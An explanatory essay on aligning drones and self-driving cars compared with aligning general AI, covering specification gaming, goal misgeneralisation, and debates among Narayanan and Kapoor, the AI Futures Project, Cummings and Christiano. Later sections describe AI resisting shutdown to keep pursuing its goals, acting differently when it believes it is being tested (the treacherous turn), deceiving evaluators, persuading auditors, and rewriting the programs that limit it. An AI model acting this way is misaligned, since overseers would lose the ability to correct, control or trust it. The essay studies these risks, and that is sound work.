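# Aligning the Goals of Drones and Self-Driving Cars, and How This Differs from Aligning General AI

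## What a goal is in a drone or a self-driving car

A self-driving car has software that steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. An autonomous drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board whose software chooses its path for at least part of the flight. Both act on goals, such as reaching the address a passenger enters or delivering the parcel a warehouse assigns. How the vehicle does this, including how fast it goes, how close it passes to a cyclist, and when it gives up and stops, follows from instructions that engineers wrote beforehand or examples they used to train the software.

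Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, rather than what they happened to write down or reward. A system's specification is the full statement of what it should do and avoid, which can be a score, a list of rules or a collection of examples. People rarely get everything they intend into a specification, and the study of alignment starts from that gap. Much of the field concerns general AI, which can take on most kinds of intellectual task, including tasks its makers did not plan for. Self-driving cars and drones are narrow systems that each do one kind of task in a bounded setting, such as driving in certain cities or inspecting power lines.

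### From sensors to steering

Engineers have traditionally built an automated vehicle as a chain of separate modules, which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will move over the next several seconds. Planning picks the vehicle's own path and speed, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. A drone has much the same chain, but it has rotors instead of wheels and must also plan its height.

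When a car comes up behind a cyclist, its perception module might detect the cyclist eleven metres away, moving at 15 km/h. The prediction module then outputs a few likely paths for the cyclist, including a swerve around a parked van. The planner compares waiting behind the cyclist with overtaking, and the controller turns the wheel. Only the planner compares outcomes for the whole trip, so most of a modular vehicle's goal is in the planner. But the other modules have their own targets, which can conflict with the planner's. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning. For example, a detector can improve its average score by finding more parked cars in the distance, even though this doesn't help the car drive safely around the cyclist.

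Modular designs remain common in industry because separate teams can develop each part, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026). The main alternative is end-to-end driving, in which developers train one model to go from sensor data to driving. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single neural network. Many end-to-end systems still contain internal maps, object lists and safety filters. Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because developers train those parts together to improve the final driving. End-to-end training changes alignment because nobody can point to a line of code that holds the goal.

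### Where the goal sits

In a conventional planner the goal is a cost function, a formula that scores each possible path so that the software can pick the cheapest. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, set out a typical motorway planner term by term. Every 50 milliseconds it computes a path for the next six seconds, in 120 steps, and looks for the lowest value of:

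total cost = progress term + sum over all steps of (lane term + obstacle term + effort term)

The progress term falls as the car gets further along the road. The lane term rises with distance from the centre of the lane, the obstacle term rises as the car nears other vehicles or objects, and the effort term rises with hard or jerky use of the steering and drivetrain. Engineers multiply each term by a weight that they choose during tuning. The weights reflect their judgement about what matters. If they raise the weight on progress far enough, the same software will drive closer to the lorry in front. The car is also subject to limits that no amount of progress can override. The limits against collision are absolute, while those for traffic rules and comfort can give way in an emergency, so the car may straddle two lanes to avoid a crash.

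A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, and developers mostly use it in training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, give the standard mathematics. At each step, the function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to the situation s, the action a and the resulting situation s′. The sum of these numbers over a whole drive is the return, G. Training then searches for the policy π (a rule for choosing actions in each situation) with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[G]. If J is higher for a policy that drives badly than for one that drives well, better training only finds the bad policy more reliably. A planner evaluates its cost function many times a second on the road, where an engineer can read it, whereas a training reward is usually used only before the vehicle leaves the factory. What remains in the vehicle is a network with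 the behavior that the reward produced.

Regulations state a self-driving car's goal in words. In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Engineers still have to turn this requirement into numbers. For example, if another driver cuts in and brakes, they have to specify how large a gap the car should have kept for that driver to count as the cause of the crash.

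In imitation learning, developers train a network to copy recorded human driving instead of writing out a goal. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe this as the usual first stage of training for end-to-end cars, followed by a stage with rewards for safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions. The network learns conventions that few engineers would think to specify, such as where in the lane people like to drive, but it also learns drivers' faults. Copying doesn't supply a destination, and the same view of a junction fits a left or a right turn, so developers also give the network a route command. A survey by Guan and colleagues lists other training signals, including expert programs to copy and people's ratings of candidate paths.

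One vehicle can combine several of these, such as a network that copies drivers, a reward that corrects it and a rule-based filter on its output. Regulated cars do not keep learning on the road, whichever of these they combine. A UN working document on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle regulation, describes retraining as producing a new version of the system, which the maker must validate again before release.

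Every such goal applies only within an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the makers designed the system. For their motorway planner, Conrad and Schildbach list German divided motorways with no pedestrians or bicycles, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, winds below about 74 km/h and speeds up to 130 km/h. Because these limits exclude pedestrians and bicycles, the cost function needs no term for a child on a scooter. The limits are therefore a large part of the specification, and someone has to check that they hold. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that older safety practice left this check to human judgement, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. A vehicle with no driver must itself detect that conditions have changed and respond safely.

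### One drone, three failures

Suppose a company gives its delivery drone a single goal, to minimise delivery time. At noon on a weekday, the fastest route to a customer crosses a school playground, and the drone flies low over the children because climbing would add several seconds. Every part of the drone works, but the company stated the goal wrongly. It wanted fast delivery without danger to anyone below, and the goal it wrote down left out the danger.

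The company adds heavy penalties for flying near people or obstacles. The drone later hits a telephone wire that its camera failed to pick out against grey cloud. The penalty would have ruled out that path if the wire had appeared in the perception module's output, so the error this time was in the drone's information about its surroundings.

Later the company expands to another town. In the town where it trained the drone, every customer's landing marker happened to be at the end of a paved driveway, but in the new town people put the marker on the lawn. The drone still steers around people and wires, but it sets down parcel after parcel at the end of driveways. The reward had always been for reaching the marker quickly, but since the marker was always at the end of a driveway in training, software that aimed for either would have earned the same score. The drone had learned to aim for the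 end of the driveway, and that goal failed in the new town.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous even though nothing in them has broken. Its users sort the causes into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives a wrongly specified level of braking as an example of the first and an object detector that misses too many obstacles as an example of the second. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts and other malfunctions. *The Safety Shell* (2023) cites a study of test drives in which faults accounted for 14% of disengagements (the moments when automated driving ends and the test driver takes over) and the two kinds of insufficiency together accounted for 69%. The 69% combines badly stated goals with weak sensing, so it doesn't show how common either is. The drone's driveway habit doesn't fit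 well into either category, because the written goal was right and the sensors worked.

Both kinds of case have occurred in real vehicles. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit the articulated bus it was following after tracking the bus's front half and disregarding its rear half. They also describe a driving system that was recalled because its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The second case raises a difficulty with the word "intended", because the system seems to have done what its engineers programmed it to do, while the law required something else. Knox and colleagues list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake in how a car drives, so a car can be well aligned with its manufacturer's goals but badly aligned with other people's. They add that the right weight for each group may change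 from one region to the next.

### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

When a trained system scores well on the stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The trained arm flipped the red block upside down instead. Another example involved reward shaping, which means giving extra reward for behaviour that designers expect to lead to the outcome. Designers added points for hitting targets along a boat-race course, to guide the boat towards the finish, but the boat went in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. The drone company could make the same mistake by counting a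 delivery as complete once the parcel is inside the customer's fence. The drone might then learn to drop the parcel from ten metres to save time.

The driveway failure is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but departs from it in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated world that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that one too. It still avoided obstacles skilfully but was penalised repeatedly, even though its inputs included its past rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck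 in one spot, a loss of skill that lowered its score far less than following the wrong partner did.

The distinction affects which repair is appropriate. Better cameras and forecasts would have saved the drone from the wire, but they would also help it find driveways faster. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that improving a planning system's model of the world can make matters worse if the system is planning towards the wrong goal. More varied training helps. In a simple game, Shah and colleagues found that agents trained on rounds of 25 steps kept gathering shields after all the monsters had gone, at the expense of the apples that earned reward. Agents trained on rounds of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, did not make this mistake. The drone company could likewise train with markers on lawns, but only if it thought of lawns beforehand.

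### Why the lines are hard to draw

The telephone wire case can be seen as a failure of sensing or of specification, since an engineer could have required the drone to stay above roof height wherever the map shows utility poles. Conrad and Schildbach similarly classify a motorway system's inability to handle an uncommon road sign as a specification failure, because the sign was missing from the specification, though a passenger would say that the car could not read the sign. Someone who classifies such cases as specification failures will find many more alignment failures on the road than someone who classifies them as sensing failures.

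Krakovna and colleagues see no objective way to tell a clever solution from an exploited loophole. They place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. That move astonished experts and proved pivotal in the game. Whether a solution counts as clever or as a loophole depends on what people wanted, which they may not have decided until they saw the result.

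Learned goals are even harder to identify, because people can observe only behaviour. Hadshar (2023) argues in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* that the published examples show systems acting as if they had the wrong goal, but cannot prove that they do. She also notes that a wrong goal and a missing skill often look alike. For example, one network learned to call a tumour malignant when the photograph contained a ruler, which could be described either as skill at finding rulers or as a lack of skill at diagnosis. At the time, she had found no real-world harm from goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues propose a partial test. If a little extra training makes the system do the intended task well in the new setting, it already had the skill and the goal was at fault. But in one of their own examples, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model, gave advice on shoplifting,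 and they could not establish whether it had misapplied a sound lesson or whether the people rating its answers in training had rewarded harmful ones.

### Three views of the work

Some researchers hold that getting systems already in use, such as cars and drones, to do what people intend is the safety research most worth doing. Others regard the alignment of general AI as a different problem, one that would remain even if every car drove perfectly. A third view is that work on narrow systems yields methods and experience that help with general ones. Four questions divide them:

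- Can people state a narrow goal well, given a bounded setting and years of practice?
- Do machines resist when people try to stop them? Grounding the drone, after all, delays its delivery.
- Does repair after failure work, as when the company adds a penalty after the playground flight, or will some failures come too late to repair?
- Do methods that work on cars and drones carry over to general AI?

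## The sceptics' case for working on systems already in use

Some researchers doubt that AI will ever cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goal, but still think safety work matters and should focus on systems that people already use, such as self-driving cars. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society a great deal, but over decades and under people's control.

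Part of the appeal of this work is that people can see and measure the problems. When a delivery drone flies low over a playground, parents see it the same day. The company can count such flights, change the software and count again, and if a child is hurt, a court can decide who pays. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a car crash, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute whether social media algorithms cause the social ills people blame on them, so the companies have had less reason to change the algorithms. There is even less to measure in AI systems that nobody has built yet.

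### Proving a system on small tasks

The best-known story about catastrophic misalignment is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes this goal literally, gains control of the world's resources, including those people need to survive, and turns them into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give an untried system that much power. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned. They argue that organisations make AI prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with consequential ones, so over-literal systems fail while the stakes are still low.

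Self-driving cars developed roughly in a cycle, in which companies improved the software until it could drive in more realistic conditions, collected data there, and used the data to improve it again. This took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, whereas AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, needed only hours of play against itself to master chess. Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems like the boat that circled for points to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended situations.

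The most detailed reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress speeds up sharply once AI automates AI research. In its reply, the group argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, however careful hospitals and courts may be. It gives the example of the social media site X, which released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours, and the company took it down only briefly. The group also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to such figures in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that most of this use is mundane, and that in one survey only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion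 on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier.

The two sides are thinking of different products, and the argument from small tasks is much stronger for cars than for general AI. A city can watch ten robotaxis before it allows a thousand, and regulators can take away the operator's licence, but a doctor can consult a chatbot that nobody had to approve.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that self-driving cars had to take two decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the cars may have taken so long only because current software learns little from each example, and later AI could learn faster. That may be right, but even a car that learned quickly would have to drive a great many miles before anyone knew how often it crashed.

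A system that behaves well on small tasks and badly on large ones is a harder problem, and general models sometimes deceive the people who test them. Narayanan and Kapoor call this an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to detect deception. But in November 2025 they and members of the *AI 2027* team signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which says that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, often in ways that evaluations miss. If so, success on small tasks is weaker evidence of how a system will behave on large ones than *AI as Normal Technology* assumed.

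### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would place most of the protection outside the AI model. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords. The attacker can ask a chatbot for a persuasive email, and the request looks like one from a marketing department. Training the chatbot to refuse harmful requests doesn't solve this, because the harm depends on facts the chatbot doesn't have. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message.

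Narayanan and Kapoor think that such defences would also protect people against a misaligned AI. They add several from safety engineering and computer security. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions, and a circuit breaker halts it when it crosses a set threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, each program can access only what its task requires. For the delivery drone, a separate program might block any flight below 60 metres over a school, which would have stopped the playground flight even though the drone's goal was wrong. Someone would still have had to think of schools, so this defence also needs a specification, though a much shorter one than the drone's goal does.

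Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who has long dismissed fears of superintelligence, proposed something similar in an older interview, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. He wanted "guardian" programs that would keep other AI programs from becoming dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor are even more confident, writing in *AI as Normal Technology* that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

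The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail later. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but nothing will protect you from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Spy agencies face opponents like that, so they also check their staff's loyalty, because no computer security can fully protect them from an employee working for the other side. The project compares alignment to these loyalty checks.

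This reply is weak for a delivery drone, whose software cannot rewrite the program that limits its height. A general model that writes code and runs on its developer's servers may be able to rewrite the programs that limit it. In the Asterisk statement, both groups agreed that people should build controls that work even if alignment fails, and that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems. They still disagree about what they call strong AGI, which could do virtually everything that top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. The *AI 2027* team thinks alignment will be essential by the time such systems exist. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect them soon, and accept that their view will have been proved wrong if people develop and deploy one within the decade.

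Many outside defences also depend on a person who can refuse to let a system continue, so it matters whether AI can change that person's mind. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They believed human persuaders were already near the limit of what is possible.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI was more persuasive than trained people. In one study, participants rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. In another study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared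 with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average gift by about 21p and professional fundraisers by about 7p.

AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Its effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

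This is strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text. It is weaker evidence about self-interest, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests that ask people to give up a £20 bonus for charity, since people often donate willingly. An inspector who approves an unsafe system has much more to lose than a small bonus. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues include AI auditors among the people a misaligned system might persuade. Drones and cars don't argue with their operators, so these findings matter mainly for general AI.

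### What makes a risk speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss. They call a risk speculative if people don't know whether it is really zero and could find out through more research or observation. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different, in their view, because its probability depends mostly on events nobody can know in advance. They consider misalignment speculative, like the asteroid risk, because the danger depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can test.

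The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction is incoherent. Someone with perfect foresight would also give nuclear war a probability of either 0 or 100%. Everyone else has to guess, and the guesses vary. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project also compares the sceptics to people who thought in early March 2020 that the new coronavirus was too uncertain a threat to worry about.

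Even if the distinction holds, it doesn't follow that catastrophic misalignment deserves little research. Astronomers dealt with their uncertainty about the asteroid by measuring it. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this, since they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. Their definition is a better argument for caution about drastic laws. For example, if governments restricted powerful AI to a few companies, this would concentrate power and harm the public even if the risk turned out to be zero. The case for putting cars and drones first has to rest on other grounds, such as how much harm this work prevents and how reliably people can check it.

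### Four car companies and the drones left out

Self-driving cars also supply Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that ordinary business incentives can make AI safer. They compared four companies as they stood in April 2025:

- Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had a reputation for expanding cautiously and sharing information voluntarily. It also had the best safety outcomes.
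- Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, expanded more aggressively and had worse outcomes. Regulators revoked its licence, and it was due to shut down that year.
- Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it.
- Tesla had also been aggressive, and critics often accused it of using its customers as beta testers. It faced lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, but the eventual cost to the company was still unclear.

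Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety contributed to these commercial results. They partly credit regulators, who imposed fairly light rules but could always revoke a licence. Four companies are too few to establish that safety had this effect, since they also differed in money, technology and timing, and Tesla's result wasn't yet known. Cruise is the most convincing case because the loss of its licence directly links its poor safety record to the failure of its business. It also suggests that the incentive to be safe depends on someone having the power to stop the cars.

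The comparison doesn't cover armed drones. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They consider it a real concern, and their remarks on nuclear technology suggest why military AI might turn out differently from civilian AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no similar race in nuclear power, where an accident mostly harms the country that runs the plant. When an armed drone hits the wrong target, the victims are usually in another country. They aren't customers, they may have no court to go to, and the records may be secret. Leaving out military AI is a large gap in the argument, since the AI Futures Project names the military, governments and AI companies as the three groups whose use of AI matters most.

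### Five lessons from the road

Missy Cummings, an engineer with 20 years' experience designing and testing unmanned systems, became senior safety adviser at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in late 2021. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), her article in IEEE Spectrum, sets out five lessons from her time there.

Cummings argues, first, that automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors. NHTSA described driver error as the last event in the chain leading to 94% of accidents and warned against reading it as the cause, but supporters of self-driving cars cite the figure as the share of accidents that human drivers cause. Cummings lists several crashes that she blames on faulty software, including a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in 2021 and a TuSimple lorry that hit a concrete barrier in 2022. These cases show that software makes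 dangerous mistakes, but not whether it makes more of them than people do.

Cummings's second lesson is that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. In phantom braking, a car brakes hard for no obvious reason and the vehicle behind may run into it. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about this in two Tesla models. When Cummings wrote, experts had not explained the braking, and self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as cars with human drivers.

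The third lesson concerns judgement under uncertainty. In June 2022, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across oncoming traffic, then stopped in the middle of the junction. Its software had predicted that an approaching car would turn, although the car was moving too fast to do so. The car went straight on and hit the robotaxi, injuring passengers in both. In *Deploying AI*, a set of slides on the same lessons, Cummings quotes an account that the robotaxi chose the option with "the least potential for a serious collision". If that account is right, the robotaxi pursued a reasonable goal using a wrong forecast, and better alignment in the narrow sense would not have prevented the crash.

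Cummings's fourth lesson is that maintaining AI is as important as creating it. The robotaxi that hit an articulated bus in March 2023 was also a Cruise car. The company blamed a model that had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The model had rejected lidar data that showed the rear correctly. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses could run into the same problem, much as the delivery drone did when customers put their markers on lawns.

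Only the fifth lesson, that AI affects the larger system around it, is mainly about goals. Developers design self-driving cars to stop when they can't work out what is happening. This protects the passengers and is a good goal for one car on an empty street, but stopped cars can block a road for hours and get in the way of emergency services. In San Francisco, a Waymo car held up traffic because a back door wasn't fully closed. One driver got stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their operations centre, and a firefighter had to break the window of a Cruise car to remove it from the scene of an emergency.

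Cummings opposes a ban on self-driving cars and even a pause on AI. She wants regulators to set operating limits, issue permits and hire enough technical staff to do this well. On her slides, she applies the same five lessons to every kind of algorithmic decision maker, but most of her cases involve prediction, sensing or maintenance. Work on deployed systems would be worthwhile even if alignment were solved, because it addresses problems like these, but much of it may therefore not help solve alignment.

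### Driving as a warning sign

Other sceptics have used self-driving cars to judge how close general AI is. In an older post on his website, the roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's self-driving car project, who expected driverless cars to spread over the following 30 to 50 years. Brooks agreed, and offered the estimate as a reality check for people who expected general AI soon.

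Etzioni made a related argument in a 2020 article, which a forum post titled *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. He argued that certain achievements, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, would warn that general AI was coming, as canaries once warned miners of gas. The *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that if general AI is close by the time these signs appear, people will have started to prepare too late. The forum post adds that practical self-driving cars would already require solving limited versions of AI safety, although those solutions might not scale up to general AI.

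Driving has turned out to be a poor guide to the timing, because self-driving cars and language models were advancing at different rates. In March 2023, the same month that the Cruise car hit the bus, OpenAI released GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10% of test takers on the bar exam. Etzioni also warned in his article that it would be too late to prepare once a machine passed the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that language models could arguably pass it already, and concluded that the test had measured less than people thought. A sceptic who wants to wait for a warning sign needs to say in advance which result would count as one.

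### The position in November 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since updated their view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly that happens. They describe alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences. They say the most neglected part is resilience, which in the 2025 essay meant acting now to improve society's ability to deal with unexpected developments.

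Kapoor and colleagues have also changed how they use self-driving cars as an example. In 2025, they used the four companies to show that caution is rewarded. They now describe the cars as safer than human drivers, and cite resistance to them as an example of how defending the status quo can hold back progress. On that view, applied safety work includes helping to get good systems onto the road, in addition to blocking bad ones.

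They also pay more attention now to recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. The 2025 essay gave it little space, but later that year they admitted in AI as Normal Technology that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. They now plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected AI agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between open-ended research and tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved rapidly. They will repeat the tests with better models.

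## The case that aligning general AI is a different problem

Kapoor and colleagues see a gap between open-ended research and tasks with easily checked answers. Other researchers treat general AI as a separate problem for a similar reason. Driving is mostly easy to check, because anyone watching can see within seconds whether the car stayed in its lane and left the cyclist enough room. People may ask a general AI for a drug design or a plan to reorganise a company, and may be unable to tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

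The 2022 post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* argues for keeping the two apart. Its author, Paul Christiano, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small group that works on the theory of alignment. He developed the point in an exchange with Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who expects tools that find dangerous flaws in general AI to help with cars as well. Christiano agreed that near-term uses of alignment research could be a top priority for people who want to do good. But his own research was mainly about two problems that he thought would be important in advanced AI and hardly arise in cars. A model might answer questions with what a human would say instead of what is true, or it might recognise when it is being tested and act differently when it is not.

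### What a human would say

ARC's 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* illustrates the danger of rewarding an AI for giving the answers people would give. It imagines an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors and traps and predicting what the cameras will show. Its owners train it to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. They watch the video, decide on the right answer and reward the AI for agreeing. Then a thief takes the diamond and puts a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out what the thief did, but a person watching the video would say that the diamond is safe.

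Training rewards the AI for giving the answer a person would give after watching the video, because people's judgements are the only evidence the owners have. An AI that predicts the human answer therefore scores exactly as well as one that reports the truth when people judge correctly, and higher when they are mistaken.

Adding examples of markers on lawns could have corrected the delivery drone's driveway habit, but the vault's owners can't add examples of thefts they fail to notice. Christiano expected the difference between t(x) and h(x) to matter most when an AI is planning towards a goal and can fool people permanently.

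For driving, engineers can usually find out t(x), which researchers call the ground truth. They can check the software's estimate of a cyclist's distance against a second, more accurate sensor, and its prediction of the cyclist's path against a recording of the next three seconds. Christiano also doubted that driving software would represent the physical world in a way very foreign to people. Some questions about driving can't be measured this way, such as whether braking half a second earlier would have prevented a crash, or whether a merge was rude. But most people can form a reasonable opinion of a merge by watching it, which isn't true of a drug design.

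### Good behaviour under test

Christiano also worried that an AI might understand that people are evaluating it, and behave differently if it later believes it can do as it likes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version, the treacherous turn, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, an AI with the wrong goal cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. It acts on its goal only when they can no longer stop it. If this can happen, passing tests on small tasks doesn't show that a system is safe, because a dangerous one would pass too.

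Driving software computes much the same thing at a simulated junction as at a real one, and its inputs contain no information about the engineers testing it. Another participant in the exchange with Casper pointed out that cars are unsafe because they lack the ability to drive perfectly, not because they choose not to.

Cars have been built to cheat on tests, though. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during it. People wrote that software deliberately, and other people exposed it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Christiano worried that a model could learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and that it might also recognise the equivalent of the road test.

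### Why Christiano rejects cars as a yardstick

ARC's project on mechanistic anomaly detection shows why Christiano didn't want people to judge his work by its use in cars. Researchers examine a model's internal workings for signs that it reached an answer for an unusual reason, even if the answer looks normal. In the vault, such a method might detect that the AI's prediction of a diamond on camera now depends on the picture. Someone who builds cars would take "anomaly detection" to mean spotting something unusual on the road, such as a mattress. Christiano thought it much less clear that realistic failures in cars involve the kind of hidden difference his method is meant to detect.

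Christiano thought a reviewer who cared about cars would be right to ask why ARC was doing so much theory instead of finding out which failures cause the most crashes and fixing those. He chose theory because he feared that researchers might be unable to study his two problems in real systems until shortly before the problems became catastrophic. He also worried about honesty, since some people might support his research believing it would make cars safer. He made an exception for adversarial testing, in which researchers search for inputs that make a system fail, because it could plausibly help both his research and car safety.

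He also had an unusual view of human values. His research rarely involved inferring their subtleties, because almost everything he cared about concerned very simple preferences. Another participant gave the examples of not killing everyone and leaving people in control of decisions. Hardly anyone disagrees about human extinction, though people do disagree about how assertive a car should be at a crowded crossing. On this view, a catastrophe is unlikely to come from an AI that slightly misjudges what people want, and more likely to come from one that knows what they want but pursues something else. A self-driving car, however, has to get the subtleties right, and a method that could establish whether its software knows the car is on a road might still miss that it overtakes a little more riskily than people do.

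But even simple preferences get complicated in unusual cases. For example, if an AI persuaded everyone to hand over control, it would be unclear whether the AI had left the decision to people.

Christiano also worried that companies might use alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", and that people who found these systems annoying would turn against alignment itself. Casper quotes this concern in *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications* and has no objection to it.

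### Instrumental goals

Neither of Christiano's problems would be very dangerous if an AI had no reason to deceive anyone. Bostrom's 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, gave a general reason why an AI might. He argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable AI need not share human values. He also argued that certain intermediate goals, which researchers call instrumental goals, are useful for almost any final goal. They include staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's abilities and acquiring resources.

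In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot told to fetch coffee. Nobody has programmed the robot to value its survival, but it can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. Russell and colleagues had earlier modeled this choice mathematically as the off-switch game.

A delivery drone's planner only compares flight paths, and none of them involves disabling the radio link that carries the order to land, even though being grounded would delay the parcel. Conrad and Schildbach's motorway planner looks six seconds ahead, which is too short a time to acquire resources. An instrumental goal only becomes a threat in a system that can represent the people who might stop it, take actions that affect them and plan far enough ahead to benefit from doing so. A general agent that writes code and sends messages can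 take such actions, and agents can plan further ahead as models improve.

Russell also argues, more mathematically, that if a system controls n variables but its stated goal depends on only k of them, it will often push the other n − k to extreme values when doing so improves the score even slightly. The playground flight is an example, because the company's goal depended on time but not on height above people. A car controls few variables, and physics and the road limit most of them. An AI that runs a company would control thousands, and its owners would have to notice which important ones their goal had omitted.

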